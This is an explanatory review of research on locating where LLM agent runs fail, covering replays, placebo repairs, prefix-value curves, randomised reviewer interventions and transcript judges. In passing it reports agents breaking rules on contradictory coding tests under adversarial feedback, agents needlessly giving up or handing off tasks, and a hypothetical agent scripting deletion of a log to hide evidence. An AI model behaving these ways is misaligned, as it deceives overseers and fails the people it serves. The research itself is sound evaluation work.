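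The tasks come from a simulated online retailer, where agents compensate customers for late deliveries and handle product recalls. To select repeatable failures, Canale and Soulis kept a failed run only if the agent failed again in at least one of two new attempts at the task and succeeded in at most one of five restarts from the run's first irreversible action. That left 62 failures, averaging 66 steps. Thirteen models diagnosed them, and the researchers ran five continuations for each repair and five for each placebo. They removed or shortened any free text in the replacement action so the diagnosing model couldn't use it to tell the agent what to do.

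The highest-scoring model, xAI's Grok 4.7, proposed repairs that succeeded in 55.8% of continuations. Subtracting 4.5 points for the placebo gives a score of +51.3 (95% interval from 40 to 63). The lowest score was +32.3. None of the 78 pairwise differences between models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so the experiment doesn't establish which model is best.

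When the researchers restarted runs from random steps with the agent's own action, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded. Without a placebo, a worthless diagnosis could have scored that high, so the placebo was needed even though it lowered each model's score by only 2 to 12 points.

One failed run of 44 steps shows how much the choice of step can matter. The agent had sent the customer an incomplete email at step 43, or at least one that didn't meet the task's requirements. Different models proposed these repairs:

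| Proposed repair | Success with repair | Success with placebo | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read an order at step 34 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +60 |
| Change a refund at step 42 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | −60 |
| Send a different email at step 43 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +80 |

The changed refund made things worse, which the raw success rate of 0 wouldn't have shown because the original run had also failed. But a different outcome in one continuation changes any of these scores by 20 points. When the researchers asked the same model for a second set of diagnoses, its average score changed only from 37.1 to 33.5, but its score on each individual failure changed by an average of 21 points. The method is therefore much better at comparing conditions over many failures than at determining what happened in one.

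Interventions late in a run often come too late to repair it. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored +45.2 when it could choose any step, but +28.1 when it had to choose the last one. Models that chose the last step when free to choose any step repaired 90% of those runs, but these were mostly failures where a single final action was missing.

Intervening early has a drawback too, because it leaves the agent more chances to go wrong afterwards. In a second test, models monitored a run as it unfolded, without access to its outcome, and could replace one irreversible action. GPT-6.1 Sol's score fell to +30.6. The model tended to intervene early by making the agent read something, after which the agent could still repeat its mistake. The three other models that took both tests showed no clear difference, so this may be specific to GPT-6.1 Sol.

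### Why a repair may not be the cause

Canale and Soulis give the example of an agent that skips the refund policy at step 5 and issues the wrong refund at step 40. Making the agent read the policy at step 5 repairs the run, and so does making it issue the right refund at step 40. Their score accepts either repair. The difference may not matter to an operator who wants the customer refunded correctly, but it matters to someone trying to stop the agent from skipping policies.

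A successful repair shows that a different action at that step was enough to make the run succeed. It doesn't show that the problem began there, or even that the original action was a mistake, since a later action can compensate for an earlier error.

A failed repair doesn't show that a step played no part in the failure either. For five of the 62 failures, no model produced a repair. The average score was +13.4 for the 13 failures whose final state contained three or more kinds of error, compared with +73.5 for the 12 that combined a missing or incomplete email with a missing refund. If a run contains several independent mistakes, correcting only one of them still leaves the run a failure. As with backup causes, the experimenter would have to change several things at once to see what each contributes.

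### The chance of success at every step

Instead of testing one suspected step, an experimenter can restart the agent from many points in the same run and see where its chances fall. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, from October 2026, does this for coding agents on SWE-bench Verified. Its prefix value is

V(h_t) = Pr(success | history h_t, same agent, remaining steps)

where h_t is everything up to and including step t, and the experimenter restores the matching world as well. A run that starts with a 50% chance and fails must lose all 50 points somewhere. The drop at step t, V(h_{t−1}) − V(h_t), is that step's share of the loss, and the drops add up to the starting chance. Each drop is the negative of the advantage of the agent's action, so nobody has to propose a better action first.

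The researchers had an agent attempt 150 tasks eight times each and studied failures on tasks where it succeeded two to six times. They measured curves for 47 failed runs with one Qwen model and 60 with a smaller one. For each curve, they restarted the agent eight times from each of a series of points five or ten steps apart, added points where the curve fell most, and raised the number of restarts to 32 at the points on either side of the largest drop. Each curve for the first model took an average of 331 restarts.

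In one run, the agent was fixing a spacing bug in the plotting library matplotlib. After step 5, where it had read the relevant code, 9 of 32 restarts succeeded. At step 6, it decided that the fix belonged in a different part of the library and searched for that part. None of the 32 restarts after step 6 succeeded. The search didn't change any files, so the wrong idea in the agent's history must have caused the failures. Three language-model judges identified step 17, where the agent stated the wrong diagnosis, as the cause, and one identified step 49, a test run that passed.

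The researchers call a curve a cliff if one drop accounts for at least half of the loss, and an erosion otherwise. Most failures were erosions: the first model had 30 erosions and 17 cliffs, and the second had 40 erosions and 20 cliffs. In a typical erosion, the agent's chance of success fell over many steps, so no single step can properly be called the cause of the failure.

### Certifying a point of no return

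A few failed restarts don't prove that a run is beyond saving. If the true chance of success were 15%, eight restarts would all fail more than a quarter of the time. The researchers therefore required the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval for the chance of success to be below 0.15. A step with no successes in 24 restarts meets this requirement, with an upper end of 0.10, but a single success raises the upper end to 0.19. They identified the earliest step that met the requirement in all 47 runs.

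"No return" therefore means a chance of success below 15%, with some risk of error. The procedure also tests some later steps less thoroughly than others, and it seems to have failed in at least one case. In a run on the documentation tool Sphinx, it certified step 76 as the point of no return, but the fitted curve still drops by about 0.21 at step 98, which couldn't happen if the chance had stayed below 15% since step 76.

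The result also depends on how many steps the agent has left. Each restarted agent got only what remained of the original 100 steps, and 31% of the first model's restarts used them all up. When the researchers restored the full 100 steps in ten of that model's runs, the largest drop moved by more than three steps in four of them. For the second model, the largest drop moved later in all ten runs. Some of the measured loss therefore comes from having fewer steps left rather than from anything the agent did.

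### How the curves compare with judges

The researchers also asked language-model judges to find the first mistake in each run. Two OpenAI models, GPT-5.5 and o3, gave the same answer for 21 of the 57 runs (47 failed and 10 successful). The judges agreed with the curves even less often. Of 162 steps blamed by four judges, only 7 matched the largest drop, and at 107 the researchers measured no drop.

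This comparison is slightly biased against the judges. In simulations, the researchers' procedure found the exact step with the largest drop in only 28% of cases, so even a perfect judge would often disagree with the measured step. The researchers also sometimes ran only 16 restarts on each side of a blamed step, which is often too few to detect a modest drop. But 7 out of 162 is about 4%, and noise in the curves can't explain all of the gap between 4% and 28%.

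A more practical test is whether the information helps someone decide when to abandon a run and start over. The researchers estimate that abandoning runs and starting over at the point their curves recommended would raise the success rate from 0.44 to 0.57, while doing this at the steps the judges chose would lower it by 0.03 to 0.08. The first estimate assumes that nobody abandons a run that was going to succeed. In 240 real fresh starts, each limited to the number of steps left in the original run, the agent succeeded 39% of the time, less than the predicted 45% but more than the 26% for continuing.

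### Whether the restored state is the same

All of these measurements require the restored state to match the original. The coding study checked this by rerunning the recorded commands and comparing their outputs. Only 70 of 94 runs matched throughout, and the researchers dropped the rest. *Lost in Recovery* (2026) studies agents that operate a computer's graphical interface, where small differences in timing can make a replay diverge from the original run. It retries a replay up to three times and also excludes cases that still fail. Dropping bad replays is sensible, but the remaining runs may come from unusually predictable tasks.

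A restored state can also look identical to the original but behave differently. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, tested this in a simulated environment where tool calls sometimes fail at random. They used a fixed script in place of a language model, so any difference had to come from the environment. They saved 24 states and restored each one, with an identical digital fingerprint, in a program started with the same random seed as the original. The restored run still diverged from the live one in 9 of the 24 states when 5% of tool calls failed, and in 20 when 20% failed.

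A seed fixes the sequence of random numbers a program draws. By the time Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved a state, the live run had already drawn many of these numbers, but the restored program started again from the beginning of the sequence. Once they also saved and restored the position in the sequence, all 24 states matched at both failure rates. Rebuilding a state by repeating all the earlier actions also worked, because it drew the same numbers.

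Comparing a restored run with an unedited live run exposed the problem. Pakhomov and Nijkamp want researchers to report how often the two agree, a figure they call a replay certificate. Two other checks that might seem reasonable would have missed the problem. Five restored copies of each state always agreed with each other, because they all started from the same wrong card. The final grade also never differed from the live run's, because the script retried failed calls until they worked.

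### Same luck or same odds

Only some questions need an exact replay. Suppose a tool call fails at step 30, the agent gives up at step 45, and someone asks whether this particular run would have succeeded if the call had worked. To answer that, the experimenter has to keep all the other luck the same, which requires an exact replay. This is the same-patient, same-luck question from the sepsis example, except that a simulator lets the experimenter set the luck instead of making assumptions about it.

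Measuring how much a repair helps on average only requires that random events have the same probabilities in the restored runs as in the original. It is then better to draw those events anew in each continuation. If all five continuations start from the same point in the random sequence, they may face the same tool failures and give less information than five independent runs would. Canale and Soulis's placebo is a comparison of this kind, in which the agent makes new choices in every continuation.

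When a model runs on another company's servers, a rerun may at best give each output the same odds as before, without reproducing the original output. Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests with identical seeds to one hosted model, and none of the four pairs they could compare gave the same answer. On a system they controlled, all 34 calls matched. The hosted sample is tiny, but it is reason enough to test whether a hosted model repeats its outputs before relying on exact replay.

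The right standard also depends on what the experiment will use next. In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) replayed the recorded code of 71 failed runs from AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday apps. Under the declared settings, 42 runs matched in printed text, database changes and test results. When they reset the random generator before each interaction, 68 matched. When they compared only database changes and test results, 66 runs matched under the declared settings and 70 matched with the resets. Most of the mismatches were in the text of login tokens, which made no difference to the recorded code, but a live agent would read that text and might react to it.

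In another case, two reconstructions of a run had matching databases but behaved differently after a logout. The agent had logged in 20 times, and its login tokens were all different in one reconstruction and all the same in the other. Both reconstructions passed every check. Liu and Lu then logged out with the latest token in each and tried to use the first one. It still worked in the reconstruction with different tokens, adding one playlist row to the database, but failed in the other, adding none. Either reconstruction would have been fine for an experiment that never logged out.

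### Changing the history but not the world

Even after restoring a state perfectly, an experimenter can make a change that doesn't measure the intended effect. Many experiments edit only what the agent reads about its past and leave the files and databases alone, which measures a direct effect of the history. To estimate the total effect of a mistake, the experimenter has to restart from before it happened or change the history, files and databases together.

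In the first experiment of *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (November 2026), an agent fills in a grid, such as a weekly meal plan, by looking up the right value for each square. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues saved 319 states where the agent had entered a wrong value, left that value in the grid, and had GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 take over. They scored up to three of the squares that still needed the right value.

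Adding a truthful note with the mistake and the correct value raised the score to 66%, from 51% with an empty note of the same length. Rewriting the history so that the agent seemed to have entered the correct value itself lowered the score from 50% to 44%. Both histories contained the right answer, so seeing it wasn't enough to raise the score. The new model lost more on the other squares than on the corrected one, so treating that square as finished and not going back to it can't fully explain the drop. The two edits also differ in who appears to be speaking and where the text appears, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of truthfulness.

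The second experiment changed the world as well. Pakhomov and colleagues stopped an agent in AppWorld just after it had changed a database. They then set the database to its state before or after the change, and independently made the receipt in the history report success or failure. Across 65 tasks and 1,040 continuations, these were the success rates:

| Receipt in the history | Change absent from the database | Change present in the database |
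|---|---|---|
| Reports failure | 45.4% | 38.5% |
| Reports success | 28.5% | 48.8% |

A receipt reporting that a change succeeded lowers the success rate by about 17 points if the change never happened and raises it by about 10 points if it did. The receipt's direct effect therefore depends on whether the experimenter holds fixed a world with the change or one without it. The total effect of making the change is only about 3 points when the receipt is accurate in both cases. An experimenter who edited only the receipt could report a large harm or a large benefit from an event that made little difference overall.

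A false failure receipt can lead the agent to repeat an action. In 40 of the tasks, the original action had added a row to the database. Claude Sonnet 5 added the row again in 51% of continuations when the receipt falsely reported failure, compared with 4% when it correctly reported success. The failure receipt also stated that no data had changed, so some of the effect may come from that wording. Pakhomov and colleagues repeated the experiment with six more models, and the interaction between receipt and database was clearly positive in six of the eight models.

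The same problem arises with an agent that may have planned to hide evidence. If the agent has already written a script to delete the log, removing the plan from its history leaves the script in place. The script would still delete the log, and the experimenter might wrongly conclude that the plan had no influence.

### From the next action to the whole run

Full reruns take a lot of compute, and later steps can differ for reasons unrelated to the change. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) therefore holds everything before a decision fixed, changes only what the agent can see at that point, and compares the agent's next actions. This shows the change's effect on that decision more clearly, but a small difference in the next action may have a large effect later, or none.

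In *Bridge Evidence*, Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee (2026) looked for this kind of mismatch in a search agent. One question asked for the political party of the sixth governor of Hawaii. An early search returned a passage identifying Linda Lingle as the sixth governor. The question and this passage alone weren't enough to name the party, but the passage gave the agent a name to search for, and the next search found the answer.

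To measure how common this is, the researchers gave 1,000 questions to an agent that could search up to four times. They deleted each document the agent read, one at a time, and reran the search from that point. They scored the document's effect on the whole run by whether the final answer got worse, whether the next search found less evidence, and whether the agent needed more turns. They also scored each document's usefulness by itself, by giving it to a model with no history and checking whether that model's answer improved. Over 23,322 deletions, the rank correlation between the two scores was −0.026, so a document's usefulness by itself barely predicted its effect on the run.

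The correlation was close to zero partly because the first score hardly varied. Only 3.3% of the documents improved the answer by themselves. The researchers tried search-engine rankings instead, which vary more, and the correlation was still close to zero. They also report that 35.7% of documents looked useless alone but helped the run. They point out that two unrelated scores would give 35.6%, so this figure adds no information beyond the correlation.

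A bigger weakness is the lack of a placebo. Removing any passage changes the agent's input, which can change its later actions even if the passage was irrelevant. This seems to have happened often, since deleting a document changed the quality of the final answer by widely varying amounts but improved it very slightly on average. Many of the documents that seemed to help may have done so by chance, and this noise would also push the correlation towards zero. Swapping one irrelevant passage for another would show how much the run changes when nothing important is missing.

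The Hawaii example still shows that a document can matter solely because of what it leads the agent to do next, and some evidence suggests this happens more widely. Names that helped distinguish relevant documents from irrelevant ones appeared in the agent's next query 6.1% of the time, compared with 1.5% for names found only in irrelevant documents. This is a correlation, so the agent might have searched for some of those names even without the documents.

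## Randomising interventions while agents run

Deleting a document and rerunning the search only works if the experimenter can go back to an earlier state, which is impossible once an agent has emailed a real customer. The experimenter can instead decide at random whether to intervene at each step as the agent runs.

The design comes from research on health apps. *Micro-Randomized Trials* (2015), by Klasnja, Hekler and colleagues, describes an app called HeartSteps that encourages inactive adults to walk. Five times a day for 42 days, the app decides at random whether to send a suggestion, for a total of 210 decisions per person. An ordinary trial gives the whole app to some people and withholds it from others, so it can show whether the app works but not when a suggestion helps.

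Some randomised tests of AI agents can show which model does better, but not which step made the difference. For example, the evaluation platform Arena picks an agent's main model at random once per session and compares how the sessions turn out.

*Knowing When to Intervene* (Sawarni, Xing and colleagues, 2026) randomises interventions within each run. In two of its three experiments, the agent's software pauses whenever the agent proposes a tool call, records the history so far and flips a fair coin. If it lands heads, a second model reviews the proposal and may replace it. Otherwise, the call runs as proposed. Each run gets a single score at the end.

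Using a coin flip to decide which proposals get a review makes saved states unnecessary. The result of the flip doesn't depend on how hard the task is, what the agent is planning or whether the agent has already made a mistake. Across many runs, the proposals that get a review are therefore similar to the ones that don't, even in ways that nobody recorded. If runs go better after a review by more than sampling noise can explain, the review must be the reason. The experimenter needs to see the agent's inputs and outputs, but not its internal activity.

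When an intervention isn't randomised, comparing steps with and without it can easily mislead. In *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes*, Polezhaev, Liskavets and colleagues (2026) trained a model to give advice and let agents choose when to ask for it. An agent probably asks more often when it is stuck, so the steps with advice would tend to come from worse runs, and good advice could look harmful. Polezhaev and colleagues avoid this by comparing whole sets of runs with and without the adviser. On one set of multi-step questions, the adviser raised a small model's success rate from 21.6% to 46.9%, but that comparison doesn't show at which steps the advice helped.

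### Three effects from the same runs

Statisticians call the effect of a single intervention at one point in a sequence a blip effect. Let h be the history when the coin is flipped, Y the final score and c the rule for later interventions. The blip effect is

b(h, c) = E[Y | h, do(intervene now), c] − E[Y | h, do(don't intervene now), c]

This is one entry in the table of effects for different intervention times and horizons, with the horizon set to the end of the run. Sawarni and colleagues average it over a group G of similar steps, such as all proposals to cancel an order. They estimate three quantities:

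- τ(G, random), the average blip effect when a coin also decides every later intervention
- τ(G, none), the average blip effect when no interventions follow
- Δ(G) = V(intervene at every step in G, and nowhere else) − V(never intervene), where V is the expected score of a whole run under a policy

The first two can differ a lot. Suppose an agent has to cancel a customer's order. At step 1 it proposes an order to look up, and 40% of the time it picks the wrong one. At step 2 it proposes to cancel the order it looked up. A review at either step always catches the mistake, and the run fails only if the mistake gets through both steps.

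If no later step can be reviewed, reviewing step 1 raises the success rate from 60% to 100%, an effect of 40 percentage points. If a coin flip determines whether step 2 is reviewed, half of the mistakes that a review at step 1 would have caught are caught at step 2 instead. The success rate without a review at step 1 is then 80%, so the effect of reviewing step 1 is 20 points.

| Step | Effect when later reviews are random | Effect when no reviews follow | Gain from always reviewing this step and no other |
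|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Look up the order | +20 | +40 | +40 |
| 2. Cancel the order | +20 | +20 | +40 |

Nothing follows step 2, so its two blip effects are equal. Each is only 20 points because both average over the histories in the randomised runs, and in half of those a review has already corrected any mistake at step 1. The policy gain is 40 points because it compares runs without earlier reviews. Always reviewing both steps also gains 40 points, not 80, because either review makes the other redundant.

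In this example, the effect of reviewing step 1 is 40 × (1 − p) points, where p is the chance of a review at step 2. Qian (2025), in *Distal Causal Excursion Effects*, makes the same point about phone prompts that tire people when sent in succession. Two trials that send prompts at different rates will measure different effects for the same prompt. *Estimating Time-Varying Causal Excursion Effect in Mobile Health with Binary Outcomes* (2019) therefore includes the rule for later treatments in the definition of the effect.

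### Weighting by the coin

Inverse-probability weighting can estimate the first quantity by weighting each outcome in inverse proportion to the probability of the assignment it received. If the software reviews a quarter of proposals, each reviewed proposal counts four times and each unreviewed one counts 4/3 times, so each set represents all the proposals. If a fair coin decides which proposals are reviewed, every proposal gets the same weight, and the estimate is essentially the average score after a review minus the average score without one.

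Sawarni and colleagues reduce the noise by predicting each run's score from its history and using the weights only to correct the prediction's errors. Suppose a prediction model estimates 70% success with a review and 60% without one, an effect of 10 points, but the true rates are 80% and 60%. Runs with a review then do 10 points better than predicted, and adding this error to the predicted effect gives the true effect of 20 points. Because the experimenter knows the coin's probabilities, the estimate is right on average even if the prediction model is poor, though it is noisier.

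This method adds few assumptions. Each possible assignment must have some chance of being chosen, and the recorded outcome must be the one that the recorded assignments would produce. Runs must also not affect one another, as they might if two agents edited the same database.

Weighting becomes impractical for estimating what happens with no later reviews, because it can use only the runs in which every later coin came up tails. With ten later proposals, that is one run in 1,024, or about two of the 2,280 runs Sawarni and colleagues collected for each agent in their retail experiment.

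### Subtracting the later reviews

G-estimation uses the other runs by estimating the effect of the later reviews and subtracting it. Vansteelandt and Joffe (2014), in *Structural Nested Models and G-estimation*, call this "blipping down" and trace the method to the statistician James Robins.

In the order example, the calculation starts from the last step. A review at step 2 raises the success rate by 40 points, but only if step 1 had no review. Runs with a review only at step 2 all succeed, so the method subtracts 40 points from their average to get 60%, the rate they would have had without that review. Comparing the runs with and without a review at step 1 then gives the correct effect of 100 − 60 = 40 points.

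The same subtraction gives the value of a policy that nobody ran. When coin flips decide whether to review at both steps, 90% of runs succeed. On average, the reviews at step 1 contributed 20 percentage points and those at step 2 contributed 10. Subtracting both from 90% gives 60%, the success rate with no reviews. *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Dynamic Treatment Effects via g-Estimation* (2020) gives the general version, which also adds the effects of reviews that a policy would have included but the coin flips left out.

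All this depends on a model of how the effect of a review varies with the history. Suppose the model wrongly gives a review at step 2 the same effect in every run. It will estimate the average effect, 20 points, and subtract that from the outcome of every run with a review at step 2. The adjusted success rates become 90% with a review at step 1 and 70% without one, so the estimated effect of the step 1 review is 20 points when the true effect is 40. More runs would reduce the random error in this estimate but wouldn't correct the bias.

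For the retail experiment, Sawarni and colleagues' effect model has 24 inputs, including the proposed tool, whether an earlier call returned an error and whether an earlier review changed a proposal. They fit it separately for four stages of the task. The model is flexible enough to avoid the mistake in the example if the reviewer changed something, but it can't capture differences that its inputs leave out. The effects with no later reviews and the policy gains all depend on a model of this kind, while the weighted estimates don't.

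Vansteelandt and Joffe show that g-estimation and an efficient form of weighting are equally precise for a single randomised treatment. The reason to accept the extra assumption here is therefore that a sequence of later reviews follows.

### Which tool calls are worth reviewing

In τ-bench Retail, agents handle requests from a shop's simulated customers. Sawarni and colleagues tested GPT-5 nano and Claude Haiku 5.5, with the stronger GPT-6 Luna as the reviewer. The reviewer could approve a tool call, replace it or suggest a question for the customer, but it couldn't look anything up in the database.

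For GPT-5 nano, reviews helped on average both when the agent read data and when it changed data. The 95% intervals for individual tools were above zero for cancelling orders and changing items but included zero for changing the payment method. For Claude Haiku 5.5, the average effect over all reading calls was close to zero, but reviews of account-detail calls seemed to help.

This experiment also tested the g-estimates. The researchers chose nine policies, such as reviewing every order-details call and nothing else, and ran GPT-5 nano 456 times under each. Every policy did better than never reviewing. The directly measured gain fell within the model's 95% interval for eight of the nine policies, and the measured and modelled intervals overlapped for all nine. Because the direct estimates are noisy too, one miss in nine is about what one would expect if the model were right. However, the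 model's intervals are wide enough that the measured gains could fall within them even if its estimates were inaccurate, and the test covers only one weak agent in one simulated shop. It also tests the gains from policies, so it gives less support to the separate estimates for single reviews with none following.

The method is attractive mainly because it needs fewer runs. Testing nine policies directly took 4,104 runs, whereas the 2,280 randomised runs can be reused for any policy that the effect model can describe.

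In ToolSandbox, agents complete tasks on a simulated phone and can earn partial credit. Reviewing GPT-5 nano's calls to the tool that builds a timestamp from a date and time raised the score by an estimated 6.9 points (95% interval 1.2 to 12.6). For the wider category of time and calculation tools, the estimated gain was 1.8 points (95% interval −0.2 to 3.8). Someone who looked only at the category might have decided that reviewing those calls wasn't worthwhile.

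The timestamp result could still be due to chance. Sawarni and colleagues examined 49 overlapping groups of tool calls and did not adjust their intervals for the number of groups. If reviews had no effect, we would expect about two or three of the 49 intervals to exclude zero by chance. They treat such findings as candidates for a new trial that specifies its target in advance, which seems right.

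### Early and late interventions

The same design can show whether early interventions matter more than late ones, though the two studies that tried this were inconclusive. Qian estimated how HeartSteps suggestions in the first five weeks affected the daily step counts of 37 people in week six. The first suggestion raised the count by an estimated 344 steps a day (interval −74 to 761), and the effect changed by an estimated −3.4 steps with each later decision point (interval −7.5 to 0.7). Qian concludes that early suggestions had the larger effect despite being further from the outcome, but both intervals include zero, so the data are also compatible with no effect and no trend.

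Sawarni and colleagues found the opposite pattern in ImpossibleBench, a coding benchmark in which some problems have contradictory tests. Their agent, Qwen3.5 Flash, had up to six attempts at each problem and could stop and report that the tests were inconsistent. After each of the first five failures, a coin flip determined whether the agent received a neutral note or adversarial feedback that encouraged it to break the rules. The outcome was whether the researchers detected a violation by the end of the run.

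| When the feedback came | Increase in violations, percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| After the first failure | 3.3 | 0.6 to 6.1 |
| After the fifth failure, with one attempt left | 9.4 | 2.9 to 15.9 |
| When fewer than half of the tests passed | 0.3 | −1.7 to 2.2 |
| When at least 80% but not all of the tests passed | 5.7 | 2.3 to 9.2 |

These results don't clearly show that the agent becomes easier to corrupt as it runs out of attempts. The estimates for the first and fifth failures differ by 6.1 points, but if they were independent, the interval for that difference would run from about −1 to 13, which includes zero.

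The runs that reach a fifth failure are also a selected group, because a run ends as soon as the agent solves the problem, reports the tests or breaks a rule. These runs probably include a larger share of problems that can't be solved honestly, and they exclude runs in which the agent broke a rule early. The coin flip makes the comparison fair within the group that reaches a given failure, but it doesn't make the groups comparable with each other.

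The first and fifth failures also differ in what follows them. After the first, an agent that keeps failing gets four more coin flips, and if those stay random, it has a 15 in 16 chance of getting adversarial feedback later anyway. This can shrink the effect of the first note, just as a possible review at step 2 shrank the effect of reviewing step 1. No coin flips follow the fifth failure, so later feedback can't shrink the effect of that note.

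The difference by test results is somewhat clearer, since those two intervals do not quite overlap. But the researchers randomised the feedback, not how many tests the code passed, so the difference may come from the kinds of problems the agent nearly finishes.

### Averages and single runs

The coin-flip design estimates average effects for kinds of steps. Sawarni and colleagues suggest that these effects can also indicate whether a particular decision contributed to a failure, but reviewing timestamp calls may help on average even if most failed runs that contain such a call failed for some other reason. The estimate also depends on the reviewer. If a mistake is visible only in the database, a reviewer who can't look there won't catch it, and the estimated effect will be zero even if the step ruins many runs.

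An average can also hide effects in opposite directions. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, had a small model watch agents and step in when it predicted failure. They describe the result as

change in success rate = p × r − (1 − p) × d

where p is the share of tasks that fail without interventions, r is the share of those failures that succeed with them, and d is the share of the original successes that fail with them. In a trial of 50 household tasks in a simulator, p was about 89%, r about 12% and d about 56%. Interventions therefore gained about 10.7 points and lost about 6.2, for a net gain of 4.5.

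Vasudev and colleagues call the two kinds of change recoveries and disruptions, but some of each would occur if the agent tried every task twice without interventions. An agent with an 11% chance of solving each task would fail on its second attempt at 89% of the tasks it had just solved. Real tasks vary in difficulty, so the figure would be lower, but the 56% must still include some failures due to chance. The net gain avoids this problem because chance affects both sets of runs equally.

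When a coin flip decides whether a run gets a review, the data can't show which runs the reviews rescued and which they spoiled, just as survival rates can't show whether two treatments save the same patients. An average effect of zero could mean that reviews change nothing or that they rescue as many runs as they spoil. Only an exact replay can show what a review would have done in a particular run.

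## Judging the cause from a finished transcript

Randomised reviews need new runs, which are sometimes impossible. An engineer may have only the log of a failed run by an agent whose model or tools have since changed. A person or a language model then has to read the log and decide where the run went wrong.

The Who&When benchmark turned this into a standard test in 2025. The task is to read the transcript of a failed run by a team of language-model agents and identify the responsible agent and the step with the decisive error. The benchmark has 126 algorithm-generated runs of at most ten steps and 58 hand-crafted runs averaging about 52 steps.

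The original results were poor. *Auditing Agent Actions Through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues, 2026) quotes GPT-4o's scores for reading each transcript in one go. It named the right agent in just over half of the runs, but the right step in 14% of the algorithm-generated runs and 4% of the hand-crafted ones. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) reports that the best original step scores were about 25% and 9%, respectively.

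Scores have risen a lot since then. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) prompted recent models directly. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested SOAP, which scores steps from a model's internal activity, on Who&When and two newer benchmarks. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collected much longer failed runs and tested a method called RCTA on them. The table gives the highest step accuracy from these three studies on each test set.

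| Test set | Right step | Conditions | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, algorithm-generated | 52.4% | GPT-5.6 Terra, direct prompt, apparently 63 runs | Zheng and colleagues |
| Who&When, hand-crafted | 39.3% | Claude Opus 4.8, direct prompt, apparently 28 runs | Zheng and colleagues |
| CORRECT-Error | 64.7% | SOAP, 8-billion-parameter model, average of seven question sets | Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues |
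| TraceElephant, CaptainAgent runs | 42.6% | SOAP, same model | Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues |
| TraceElephant, Magentic-One runs | 30.4% | SOAP, same model | Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues |
| LongRCA | 24.1% | RCTA with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, all 1,140 runs | Zhang and colleagues |

The two Who&When figures would be 33 of 63 runs and 11 of 28, so each has a margin of error of more than 10 percentage points.

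### A counterfactual definition with labels from reading

These scores count an answer as right if it names the earliest step whose correction would have made the run succeed, a counterfactual definition that *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains.

Checking whether a different action at some step would have prevented a failure takes a rerun, but the labels usually come from someone reading the transcript. The two methods can point to different steps, because a good enough early action could rescue a run that went wrong much later. If a coding agent had written a thorough test at step 1, the test might have caught the bug the agent introduced at step 40, but no reader would call step 1 the error.

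Readers also disagree with one another. For LongRCA, 22 graduate students looked for the earliest decisive error that nobody later repaired. Two students labelling the same run chose the same step in only 40.3% of 310 pairs, and their choices were more than 20 steps apart in 38.1%. Two experts then settled the disagreements, so the final labels should be better than any one reader's. Still, a method that scores 24.1% against these labels is closer to human performance than it would be if readers always agreed.

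Many failed runs contain several mistakes. Naagarajan and Streif report that 81% of the 143 transcripts in TRAIL, another set of annotated runs, have more than one marked error. Picking one of them as *the* cause is partly a convention, which may be one reason judges' choices rarely matched the measured drops in prefix value.

### Long natural failures

LongRCA's runs average 156 steps, and the median run continues for 48 steps after the labelled error. All the failures arose naturally, in tasks such as coding, travel planning and web browsing. In one run, a travel agent recorded nightly hotel prices as if they covered two nights. Later checks corrected a separate budget mistake but left the hotel figure unchanged, so the visible repair was unrelated to the cause of the failure.

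Using DeepSeek-V4-Flash, five existing methods found the right step in 2.8% to 13.2% of these runs. With the same model, they scored 30.4% to 36.4% on Who&When. The difference in length may explain the gap, but the tasks and the way each system records its steps also differ.

Zhang and colleagues designed RCTA for long logs. It splits a log into segments, has a model summarise each one and flag suspicious steps, and then retrieves the original text of those steps. If one agent acted on another's instructions, RCTA also retrieves those instructions so the model can judge whether they already contained the error. RCTA found the exact step in 24.1% of runs and came within five steps in 37.4%. On a 200-run subset that weights the five task sources equally, its score ranged from 13.5% to 31.5% depending on the model.

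RCTA correctly named the responsible agent role in 51.1% of runs. That is only 10.8 percentage points more than a rule that always names the most common responsible role for each type of task, which would score 40.3%, although the rule has the advantage of being based on the labels' frequencies. None of the other five methods scored above 27.5%.

All the methods did best on the shortest runs, but accuracy didn't always fall as runs got longer. RCTA's accuracy rose from 18.6% on the second-longest group of runs to 23.6% on the longest. Accuracy also didn't fall consistently as the labelled error moved further from the end of the run.

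### When naming the last step is enough

A rule that ignores what the transcript contains can sometimes get a very high score. Naagarajan and Streif collected failed runs from τ-bench, where agents serve simulated airline and shop customers, and scored a rule that always picks the last step as the cause.

| Agent and task | Failed runs | Last step is the labelled step |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B, airline | 39 | 67% |
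| Llama 8B, airline | 34 | 88% |
| Llama 8B, retail | 110 | 96% |

The rule works because most of these agents failed by giving up, either stopping early or handing the customer to a human when they could still have completed the task. No single action ruined these runs, so the labels mark the point where the agent gave up, which is nearly always at the end.

A judge that isn't told this convention searches for an early cause and scores low. Mistral-Small-24B, for example, matched the label in 41% of the 8B airline runs. When told that giving up counts as the decisive step, it matched 85%, slightly below the 88% from naming the last step every time.

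Naagarajan and Streif replayed failed runs to find which ones had a real decisive step. They stopped each run at every point and checked whether the correct actions could still bring the database to the required state. If a change to the database made this impossible, they counted it as the decisive step. Only 66 of 596 failures (11%) had one. The share was 36% for airline tasks and 2% for retail tasks.

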